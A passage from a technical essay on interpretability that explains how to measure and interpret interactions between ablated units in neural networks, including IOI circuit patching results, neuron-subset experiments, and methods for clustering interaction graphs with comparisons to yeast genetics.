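|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 and 0 | 4 | +4 |
| C, D | 4 and 4 | 4 | −4 |
| E, F | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 |

The other eleven pairs also have an interaction of zero, because their units are in different terms of the sum.

Ranked by single effects, C and D come first, then E and F, then A and B. Keeping the top four units gives a score of 6, although keeping A, C, D and E would give 9. A researcher following this ranking would have to keep at least five of the six units to include A or B.

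In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated pairs of units in the 20-unit first layer of a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Ablating some pairs did more damage than ablating their two units separately, and the researchers took this as a sign of redundancy.

Their results also include a case where the usual reading of the sign fails. Ablating unit 5 raised accuracy on one class of digit by 3.14 percentage points, ablating unit 10 raised it by 0.45, and ablating both raised it by 5.16. The damages are negative, so I = −5.16 + 3.14 + 0.45 = −1.57. The interaction is negative here because each unit does harm and part of that harm remains until both are ablated, not because the network needs both units to recognise this digit. A positive interaction means redundancy and a negative one means joint dependence only if both units help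 with the task.

### The metric, the ablation and the inputs

Multiplying the score by ten multiplies every interaction by ten, so the threshold for calling a pair "interacting" has to be relative to something, such as the damage from ablating a whole group. A nonlinear change of metric is more serious because it can change which pairs interact. Suppose the six-unit network answers correctly whenever its score is above 5, and the researcher measures only whether the answer is correct. Without A and B, the score is 6 and the answer is still right, so their interaction is zero. The same is true of C and D. Without C and E, the score is 5 and the answer is wrong, although it is right when only one of them is removed. Under this metric, both real pairs have zero interaction, while four pairs of unrelated units (C or D with E or F) have a positive interaction. For language models, a common metric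 that avoids this threshold is the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

The kind of ablation also affects the result. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) measured the interaction between two rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. It was +2.01 when the researchers ablated the rows fully and +0.05 when they suppressed them partially, at a strength of 0.5. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a formula for small interventions that explains part of this fall. If two interventions change the input of a later component by d₁ and d₂, their interaction is approximately

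d₁ᵀ Q d₂

where Q holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input, i.e., its curvature. Halving both changes should leave a quarter of the interaction. In DNABERT-2 it fell nearly fortyfold, so measurements with gentle interventions can be a poor guide to full ablation.

Patching and ablating the same units can also give different results. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two methods on circuits for five prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 means patching fully restores the behaviour.

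Two units may interact on some inputs but not others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and ablated the same ten attention heads on three types of prompt. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects on one type, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum on the other two. Some of this excess may come from the metric, KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, so two changes that simply add up can look like an interaction. Averaging over inputs can also hide interactions. If A and B are redundant on half the prompts and jointly necessary on the other half, their average interaction may be zero.

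### Three-way and higher interactions

A network with n units has n(n−1)/2 pairs. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 10,296 pairs of heads, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. The researcher has to test each pair on many prompts, and even testing every pair misses interactions that need three or more units.

The three-way interaction is the part of the damage from losing three units that their single damages and pair interactions don't explain:

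I(i,j,k) = Δ({i,j,k}) − Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i,k}) − Δ({j,k}) + Δ({i}) + Δ({j}) + Δ({k})

Suppose a third redundant unit G joins A and B, so that the term becomes 4·(A or B or G). Ablating any one or two of these units leaves the term unchanged, and ablating all three lowers it by 4. Every pair interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction is +4. If the term is instead 4·(C and D and H), ablating any one, two or three of its units lowers it by 4. Each pair interaction is then −4, and the three-way interaction is 4 − 12 + 12 = +4. The three-way interaction is the same in both cases, so its sign alone doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

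The damage from ablating a group of units together is the sum of the damages from ablating each unit alone and the interactions of every order among them. But a group of n units has 2ⁿ subsets to measure, and higher-order interactions are noisier because a k-way interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ measured scores, each with its own error.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that ablating the three name movers one at a time lowered the model's preference for the right name, normally 2.57, by a total of 0.30, and that ablating them together lowered it by 0.28.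 Testing only these three heads makes them look nearly unimportant and nearly additive, because backup name movers in the circuit compensate for their loss. Ablating the name movers and backups together had an effect far from the sum of their individual effects, while the effect of ablating a random set of the same size was roughly additive.

### Estimates from sampled subsets

An alternative to testing pairs one by one is to ablate many random subsets and work out afterwards which units and combinations explain the scores. One summary is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. It is the average damage from removing a unit as the researcher removes all units one after another, over every possible order. If there are no interactions above pairs, it equals

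φ(i) = Δ({i}) + ½ Σ_j I(i,j)

In the six-unit network, the Shapley values are 0 + 2 = 2 for A and B, 4 − 2 = 2 for C and D, and 1 for E and F. They sum to 10 and correct the ranking, since A and B no longer come last. But A and C have the same value even though A has a substitute and C doesn't, so Shapley values don't show how the units depend on one another.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies the same truncated formula to attention heads in three small language models, but calculates the terms from the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the heads' attention patterns. The resulting interactions therefore describe statistical dependence between heads and cannot be used to measure the damage from ablating them.

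Fourier methods keep the combinations. If f(S) is the score when only the units in S remain, the Fourier coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where |S∩T| is the number of units that S and T share. For a pair, this is −¼ times the interaction, averaged over every on/off state of the other units. In the six-unit network it is −1 for A and B and +1 for C and D.

The averaging changes the result when more than two units are redundant. With three redundant units A, B and G, the pair test on A and B gives zero because G is always on. The Fourier coefficient also includes the half of cases where G is off. A and B are redundant in those cases, so the coefficient is −½. However, about half the units are missing in a typical run, and a network that damaged may not behave like the intact one.

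*SPEX* (2025) uses these Fourier coefficients partly because small errors in the scores cause only small errors in them, but can cause larger errors in interactions calculated by adding and subtracting the scores of subsets. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large, so it can recover them from far fewer than 2ⁿ runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs only about a tenth as many runs as *SPEX*. It samples subsets, runs the model on each, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the scores, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

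Trees suit this task if the members of a large interaction also interact strongly in smaller sets, because the trees can then build a combination of three from a pair they have already found. When Butler and colleagues tested this on input words and image patches, more than 80% of the smaller sets predicted by this pattern were among the largest coefficients. That test provides no direct evidence about units inside a network, but they also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice exam questions. Interactions within a layer became more significant in deeper layers, and the method could remove more heads than a linear model without interactions could.

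*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Butler and colleagues used 5,000 runs of ProxySPEX for each set of three layers. Three layers contain 96 heads and 4,560 pairs of heads, so 5,000 runs could also have tested every pair once. Its advantage over a pair-by-pair search is in finding interactions among three or more heads, since 96 heads form 142,880 sets of three. The 2026 study also estimated one weight per head, without interactions, and searched all 1,024 heads with 300 runs. Ablating the five heads it found for mathematics problems did about as much damage as ablating five found by ProxySPEX, which had 500 runs and searched only 96 heads. Modeling interactions may therefore be unnecessary if the aim is only to find important heads. However, the comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget and did not test whether either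 method describes redundancy correctly.

### The interaction inside a patching score

Researchers who patch a single unit already include an interaction in their result, usually without measuring it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show this by comparing the two directions of activation patching. Let a be a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, and a′ a corrupted one. Copying a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run measures what the model loses, which statisticians call the natural indirect effect (NIE). Copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run measures what the model regains, the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference is the interaction between the component M and everything the residual stream carries around it:

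NIE = PIE + INT
INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Here Y(a, M(a′)) is the score on the clean prompt with M's activation taken from the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt turns on all six units of the toy network and the corrupted prompt turns them all off, A has an NIE of 0 and a PIE of 4, so its INT is −4. C has an NIE of 4 and a PIE of 0, so its INT is +4. E has an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 1, so its INT is 0. INT is therefore negative for redundancy and positive for joint dependence, which is the opposite of the sign convention for I(i,j).

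Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this on the IOI circuit with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their corrupted prompts replaced the names so that no name occurred twice. In this circuit, three kinds of heads (duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads) detect that "John" has already appeared and where. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers away from "John". Four heads illustrate how the direction of patching changes the ranking among all 144:

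| Head (layer.number) | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |

NIE, the more common choice for ranking components, underrates heads that have a substitute, while PIE underrates heads that depend on other heads. For example, restoring an induction head's activation in the corrupted run has little effect if the heads that should use its output lack other useful inputs. Keeping only the top 26 heads by PIE would drop three of the four induction heads.

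The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. If the researcher swaps the names instead of replacing them with new ones, a name still occurs twice in both prompts and the interactions almost disappear. The rank correlation between NIE and PIE then rises from 0.51 to 0.92. But none of the four induction heads is now in the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranked second with the other prompts. The ranking can therefore be incomplete even when NIE and PIE agree closely.

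INT depends on the same curvature as the formula of Tan and colleagues. It is the change in the component, multiplied by the average curvature of the later computation and by the change in everything that bypasses the component. It is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose weights come from compiling a known program. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. These benchmarks are misleading because a method can do well on them without being able to handle redundancy.

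INT shows that a head depends on the rest of the model, but not which part it depends on. To find out, the researchers ablated heads together and calculated a pair term with the same sign convention as I(i,j). All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head had negative values, from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the earlier heads. The results for backups were less consistent. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had a negative INT, which suggests redundancy, but ablating the name movers changed the importance of these three by at most 0.02. The importance of another backup, head 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

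All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a "negative name mover", a head that pushes against the right name, had positive values, even though the heads in each pair are not redundant. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 improves the score by 1.25 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact, but by only 0.62 when 8.6 is also ablated. The interaction is therefore −0.62 + 1.25 = +0.63, which means that the harm 10.7 does depends partly on 8.6.

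Groups of units can interact in the same way. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which is about 2.5 less than the sum of the separate drops, so the interaction is about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is present, but push the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

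Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a clear case of partial redundancy in a second task. The prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should favour endings above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small reduced the model's score by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which gives an interaction of +0.216. An earlier study had described most of these early MLPs as a chain, in which pairs should have negative interactions, but it had not ablated any of them together. The interaction was still +0.194 when activations were replaced with those from a single corrupted prompt instead of the average, so the result does not depend on which of these two ablations is used.

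The studies agree less on how strongly particular pairs interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) argues that one signed number is not enough to describe an interaction, because redundancy and joint dependence can cancel out, so it scores the two separately. Among 45 pairs of heads in the IOI circuit, it found the strongest joint dependence between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same kind of dependence between these heads, but the interaction, at −0.067, was the weakest that head 5.5 had with any of the four S-inhibition heads.

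### Every subset of twelve neurons

In Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. With a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons removed, it answers "Simba", the main character himself. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of such a group is necessary. He chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each, so he could measure interactions of every order instead of estimating them. His metric was the difference between the logits of the right answer and an alternative.

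In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation between subsets, and no pair had an interaction above the threshold. Subset effects also transferred to other phrasings of the questions, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly constant, so zeroing them removed a signal that the model uses for all these questions and that is not specific to any city. Additivity and transfer therefore do not show that a group carries information about the answer.

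The second experiment used two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle, with 10 or 11 questions in each of three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") into the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the final one. Random neurons never had this effect. The results for the three models were:

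| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Joint effect relative to sum (slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs above interaction threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Smallest subset that changes the answer | 1–6 neurons | 1–8 neurons | 1–7 neurons |
| Questions with two such subsets sharing no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

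Few pairs passed the threshold of 5% of the whole group's effect, but the slopes are clearly below one. A group of 12 neurons has 66 pairs, so it can be noticeably non-additive even if almost none of its pairs interact strongly. If ablating the whole group has 80% of the summed effects of ablating each neuron alone, the shortfall is 25% of the group's actual effect. Spread evenly over 66 pairs, that is about 0.4% per pair, far below the threshold.

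Yavuz calls a subset minimal if patching it changes the answer and patching any smaller subset within it does not. Two minimal subsets that share no neuron are not necessarily separate routes to the answer, because additive effects can also produce them. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 and patching each of 12 neurons lowers that lead by 1, with no interaction between them. Patching any three then changes the answer, which gives 220 minimal subsets, and many pairs of these share no neuron. The data fit this explanation. Minimal subsets that shared no neuron appeared in 13 of 15 questions where the original lead was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so he treats the comparison as exploratory.

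Subset effects again transferred well to other phrasings, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on different questions, 0.09 to 0.18 of the original margin, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 on their own question. These groups are more specific than the one for capitals, but not fully specific, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by roughly 85 to 92%. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer, which requires no information about Simba.

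### Why neurons look more additive than heads

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested additivity by ablating pairs of high-ranking neurons in different layers (184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B). For each of 16 prompts, they summed all the pair interactions and compared the total with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects. If pairs explained the shortfall, the two should rise and fall together, but the correlation was only 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. Liu and colleagues concluded that the interactions were mostly noise.

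Sixteen prompts are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation of 0.20 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The total also leaves out pairs within a layer and all interactions among three or more neurons. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, but a later layer can respond to them jointly, so the omitted pairs may account for part of the shortfall.

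Even so, the results for neurons differ clearly from those for the IOI heads, where interactions were large and followed the heads' roles. The size of the units probably explains much of the difference. An interaction depends on the product of two changes, so if each change is a tenth as large, the single effects shrink to about a tenth and the interaction to about a hundredth. A head or a whole MLP layer changes the residual stream far more than a neuron does, so it should interact more strongly relative to its own effect. Small interactions can still add up over many neurons, as the slopes in Yavuz's experiment suggest.

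The studies also tested different things. Yavuz compared subsets on the same prompt, where a scaled sum of individual effects can fit well even if every joint effect is 20% smaller than the unscaled sum. Liu and colleagues tested whether interactions explained differences between prompts, which a good fit on each prompt does not guarantee. The IOI circuit is an unusual case, famous partly because researchers found redundancy in it by ablating groups of heads. Neither neuron study started from a behaviour with known backups.

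The choice of which units to test may matter most. Yavuz chose neurons by their individual effects, both measured and estimated from gradients, and notes that this could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Liu and colleagues also tested only neurons that ranked highly individually. In the six-unit network, a search limited to the four units with the largest individual effects would test C, D, E and F. It would find the joint dependence between C and D but would never ablate A and B together.

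## Grouping units into clusters

Researchers can put the interaction scores for all pairs of units in a square matrix and treat it as a graph, where the entry for units i and j is the weight of the edge between them. They can then use clustering methods to look for groups of units with heavy edges within each group and light edges between groups. Most of these methods require weights that are nonnegative and the same in both directions, but many interaction matrices violate one or both requirements.

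### Signs, directions and thresholds

Negative weights are a problem because many methods divide by a unit's degree, the sum of its edge weights. A unit whose only interactions are +4 and −4 has a degree of zero. The usual remedy, taking absolute values, removes the distinction between redundancy and joint dependence. In the six-unit network of the previous section, the interaction was +4 for A and B, which can replace each other, and −4 for C and D, which are both necessary. With absolute values, both pairs have an edge of weight 4.

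Larger clusters can contain both positive and negative interactions. The IOI circuit, for example, has backup name movers, which take over from other heads, and S-inhibition heads, which depend on the heads that feed them. A graph of absolute values does not distinguish these two relations. Researchers can cluster the positive and negative interactions as separate graphs, but this splits up any mechanism that contains both. It is simpler to cluster by absolute value and look up the signs afterwards.

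I(i,j) is symmetric, but weights and gradients run from earlier layers to later ones, and conditional co-activation also has a direction. For example, if unit i is active on 100 inputs and unit j is active on 10 of those and no others, then i is always active when j is, but j is active only 10% of the time when i is. Researchers usually average the two values or ignore the direction, so the graph no longer shows which unit comes first.

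Measured interactions are almost never exactly zero, so researchers often delete edges weaker than a threshold. If the threshold is too low, edges caused by noise connect all the units. If it is too high, units with small effects lose all their edges, and small groups separate from the rest of the graph only because the edges connecting them to it were weak.

### Normalized cut and spectral clustering

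In a simple example, units 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, units 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge joins units 3 and 4. All weights equal 1, so the degrees of units 1 to 6 are 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 14. A good clustering method should separate the two triangles.

The simplest criterion is the total weight of the edges that a split cuts, but it tends to cut off single units. If a seventh unit hangs from unit 1 by an edge of weight 0.5, cutting it off costs 0.5, while separating the triangles costs 1. The normalized cut corrects this by dividing by each cluster's volume, the sum of its units' degrees:

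Ncut = Σ_c (weight of edges leaving c) / vol(c)

In the original graph, separating the triangles cuts one edge and leaves a volume of 7 on each side, so the normalized cut is 1/7 + 1/7, about 0.29. Cutting off unit 1, a corner that is not on the bridge, cuts two edges and leaves volumes of 2 and 12, so the normalized cut is 2/2 + 2/12, about 1.17. With the seventh unit added, the normalized cut is 0.27 for separating the triangles and 1.03 for cutting off the new unit.

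Filan and colleagues interpret Ncut/k as the probability that a randomly picked edge leaves its cluster, if we first pick one of the k clusters at random and then pick one of the edge ends attached to its units, with heavier edges more likely. For the triangles, this probability is 1/7.

There are only 31 ways to split six units in two, but about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100. Spectral clustering makes the search manageable by first solving an easier problem. It gives each unit i a number u_i, so that units joined by heavy edges get similar numbers, by minimising

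Σ_{i<j} A_ij (u_i − u_j)² / Σ_i d_i u_i²

where A_ij is the edge weight and d_i is the degree. The numbers must also satisfy Σ_i d_i u_i = 0, which prevents every unit from getting the same number. If u_i is +1 in one triangle and −1 in the other, only the bridge contributes to the top of the fraction, and the result is 4/14, exactly the normalized cut of 2/7. If the numbers can take any value, the minimum falls to 0.205, with values proportional to

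1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1

The signs separate the triangles, and the smaller values for units 3 and 4 reflect their connection across the bridge.

These numbers are an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the degrees on its diagonal. The eigenvalue is 0.205. For k clusters, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
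2. Treat each unit as a point whose k coordinates are its values in those eigenvectors.
3. Group the points with k-means, which starts from k randomly placed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every unit, and its eigenvalue is zero. The second eigenvector is the one above, so k-means finds the triangles easily.

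### The modularity score Q

Modularity, written Q, compares the weight inside each cluster with the weight expected by chance. Chance here means a random graph in which every unit keeps its degree. If T is the sum of all degrees, the expected weight between units i and j is d_i d_j / T, so units with many strong edges need a stronger link than others to count as a group. The score is

Q = Σ_c [ 2·(weight inside c)/T − (vol(c)/T)² ]

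Each triangle has an internal weight of 3 and a volume of 7, so it contributes 6/14 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, and the two together give Q ≈ 0.36. Separating unit 1 from the other five gives −0.04, and putting all six units in a single cluster gives 0. Splitting them into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 gives 0.08. The two triangles have the highest Q of these groupings, and the researcher does not have to choose the number of clusters.

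The expected weight depends on the size of the whole graph, so maximising Q can miss small clusters. Suppose the graph consists of four separate copies of the joined triangles. Treating all eight triangles as clusters gives Q = 0.73, but merging the two triangles in each copy gives 0.75, even though the connections within each pair are the same as before. In a graph of thousands of neurons, maximising Q may merge small mechanisms that are only weakly linked.

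Maximizing Q exactly is also too slow for large graphs. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) first split the units repeatedly by the signs of eigenvectors, keeping only splits that raised Q. They then picked units at random and reconsidered which cluster each belonged to, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to escape a poor solution. Both stages were important for finding good clusterings.

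### The number of clusters, overlap and stability

Spectral clustering requires the number of clusters in advance. A large gap between successive eigenvalues is a common guide. For the triangles, the eigenvalues in ascending order begin 0, 0.205, 1.17, and the jump after the second suggests two clusters. Large networks may show no clear gap. The normalized cut does not determine this number either, since it tends to rise with the number of clusters as more edges cross cluster boundaries.

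Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters and also tested other numbers in pruned, fully connected networks. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, nearly all the networks still divided more cleanly than all 320 copies with shuffled weights. With two clusters, none was significantly clusterable. Researchers should therefore try a range of numbers and disclose when a result appears at only one of them.

Standard clustering also assigns each unit to exactly one cluster. Suppose two triangles share a corner instead of being joined by an edge. The corner belongs equally to both, so two different splits have the same score and the choice between them is arbitrary. The definition of Q that Lange and colleagues use allows partial membership, with each unit's shares adding up to 1. Splitting the shared corner evenly between the triangles raises Q from 0.11 to 0.17. Lange and colleagues had encountered such cases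 in practice, but their experiments used only whole membership.

Trained networks contain shared units too. The query subcomponent that Braun and colleagues found works with one key subcomponent to attend to the previous token and with another to attend to punctuation. A clustering without overlap must either separate the query subcomponent from one of these key subcomponents or put both behaviours in one cluster.

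The result can also depend on the random starting centres of k-means. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in their large image models and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100. When the edges come from activations or ablations, the result can also vary with the inputs. A researcher can cluster each half of the prompts separately and compare the results. In the IOI experiments, changing the corrupted prompt made the interactions almost disappear, so it is also worth repeating the clustering with another kind of prompt.

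Comparing two clusterings requires a correction for chance. Two unrelated splits of many units into equal halves will agree, for about half of all pairs, on whether the two units belong together. Measures such as adjusted mutual information subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical clusters.

### Null models

Clustering algorithms return clusters even from random numbers, so researchers need to know what the same algorithm would find in a graph with no meaningful groups. The answer depends on what they hold fixed when they construct that graph.

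Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training made any difference, but training also changes the sizes of the weights, and this alone can make a graph easier to cluster. Shuffling the weights within each layer of the trained network keeps their sizes and destroys their arrangement, but it also spreads the large weights evenly over the neurons. If training concentrated the large weights on a few neurons, the trained network could differ from its shuffled copies for that reason alone. Q avoids this problem because its baseline keeps every unit's degree.

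But Q's null model is less suitable when the edges are correlations, because it treats edges as independent once the degrees are fixed, while correlations constrain one another. If unit 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with unit 2, and unit 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with unit 3, then units 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A graph of correlations can therefore look clustered by this standard because of these constraints alone. Lange and colleagues doubt that the null model is right for similarity between units, and they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks for reference.

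### Similar profiles instead of direct links

The methods above group units that interact with each other. This can fail when a network has two routes to the same result. Suppose the score is

4·((K and L) or (M and N))

so that K and L form one route and M and N form another. Removing K and L together costs nothing, because M and N still work, and the interaction between K and L is zero. Removing K and M breaks both routes and costs 4, although removing either alone costs nothing, so their interaction is +4. The same is true of K and N, L and M, and L and N. Every edge joins units from different routes. The normalized cut for separating the routes is 2, the worst possible for two clusters, while pairing K with M and L with N gives 1.

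A unit's interaction profile is its row of the matrix, which contains its interactions with every other unit. K and L have identical profiles because both interact only with M and N. M and N also have identical profiles. Clustering units by the correlation between their profiles recovers the two routes. It also keeps the signs, because positive and negative interactions of the same size produce different profiles. Similarity between profiles depends on many measurements, so an error in one of them matters less than it does for a single edge.

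Geneticists have used this method on a large scale. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) built about 23 million double mutants of yeast, covering 5,416 genes, and measured how well they grew. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, where the double mutant grows worse than expected from the two single mutants, and about 350,000 positive ones. The signs are the reverse of those for I(i,j) because geneticists measure growth instead of damage. They then grouped genes with correlated interaction profiles.

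The clusters depended on how similar the profiles had to be. At correlations above 0.4, they often corresponded to protein complexes and specific pathways. Between 0.2 and 0.4, these merged into larger clusters for broader processes such as DNA repair. At lower values, those merged into groups of genes whose proteins work in the same part of the cell, such as the nucleus. A cell has several levels of organisation, so no single number of clusters is correct. Genes with many functions, such as those for the protein Hsp90, often lay outside the clusters in sparser parts of the map.

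With a similarity threshold of 0.2, 3.12% of pairs of essential genes counted as similar, compared with 0.12% of pairs of nonessential genes. About a fifth of all genes had few interactions, and their profiles generally carried little information about their function. The profiles of neurons with small effects will probably be similarly uninformative.

For essential genes, a direct negative interaction predicted membership of a complex as well as profile similarity did. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so Costanzo and colleagues only weakened these genes. They found direct negative interactions in 63% of pairs from the same essential complex, which they attribute to the cell's limited tolerance for several partial losses in one complex. They deleted nonessential genes outright, and removing two members of the same nonessential complex often did about as much harm as removing one,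 which is joint dependence. So units that work together can have interactions of either sign, and the severity of the intervention may be part of the reason.

The map also led to predictions that the researchers tested by other means. An uncharacterised essential gene, which they named IPA1, shared many interactions with genes that process the ends of messenger RNA. Experiments showed that its protein binds to two members of the complex that does this processing, and that mutants process RNA badly. Six other little-known genes had very similar profiles, and their interactions suggested a role in transporting certain amino acids. When these genes were faulty, a transporter protein ended up in the wrong place and the cells took up less phenylalanine, one of those amino acids. These tests are stronger evidence than the clusters, which came only from measurements of growth.

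An older proposal uses the signs of the links between groups. In 2005, Segrè and colleagues simulated yeast metabolism and found that groups of genes interact "monochromatically", meaning that the links between a given pair of groups are mostly positive or mostly negative. In the example with two routes, all four links between the routes are positive, which is consistent with the routes being redundant as wholes. But real yeast may be less orderly than the simulation. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding fails to predict two thirds of experimentally observed epistasis in yeast* reports that the simulation method Segrè and colleagues used misses most of the interactions found in experiments.

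Researchers can compute complete interaction profiles for attention heads in a small model such as GPT-2 Small, where any two heads have 142 others with which to compare their interactions. For neurons, they would have to choose a subset first, and two neurons could look similar only because the subset leaves out the partners that distinguish them.

### Whether trained networks cluster

In experiments by Filan and colleagues, training made the weights of most fully connected networks and most small convolutional networks easier to cluster. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 became easier to cluster only with pruning. Comparisons with shuffled copies gave less consistent results. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, all the networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than each of their 320 shuffled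 copies. The same was true of only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, and five were less clusterable than every shuffled copy.

Even where the difference is reliable, the clusters are far from separate. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned networks on handwritten digits with dropout, and all ten beat all 320 of their shuffled copies at each number of clusters below. Dividing the average normalized cuts by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it:

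| Clusters | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Units assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 51% | 75% |
| 7 | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 90% |

The last column assumes clusters of equal size. With ten clusters, two thirds of a typical cluster's edge weight goes to other clusters. Most of the improvement over random assignment also appears in the shuffled copies, so it comes from the algorithm and the distribution of weights, not from how the weights are arranged. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes its networks as "still rather monolithic".

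A very low normalized cut can also be an artefact. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, the cut was sometimes near zero because small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. They retrained these networks until the cut was clearly higher, since they felt that a near-zero value did not describe the bulk of the network.

They also tried to produce clusters deliberately by adding a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which are low when a graph is easy to divide. In small networks without pruning, this lowered the average normalized cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the new networks averaged 8.14. The penalty made the weights easier to cluster mainly by changing their distribution. With pruning, the networks had a lower average cut than their shuffled copies (5.51 against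 6.31), but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

Another method randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, then strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. Fully connected networks that started this way were more clusterable after training and no less accurate. Since the tags were unrelated to the task, clusters in a trained network may partly reflect its starting weights.

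Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters, which is 1/k for k random clusters, in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. When they divided a layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, the share was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance, and they describe the clusters as "highly enmeshed". This is compatible with the results of Filan and colleagues, whose clusters were cleaner than chance but still shared most of their connections with the rest of the network.

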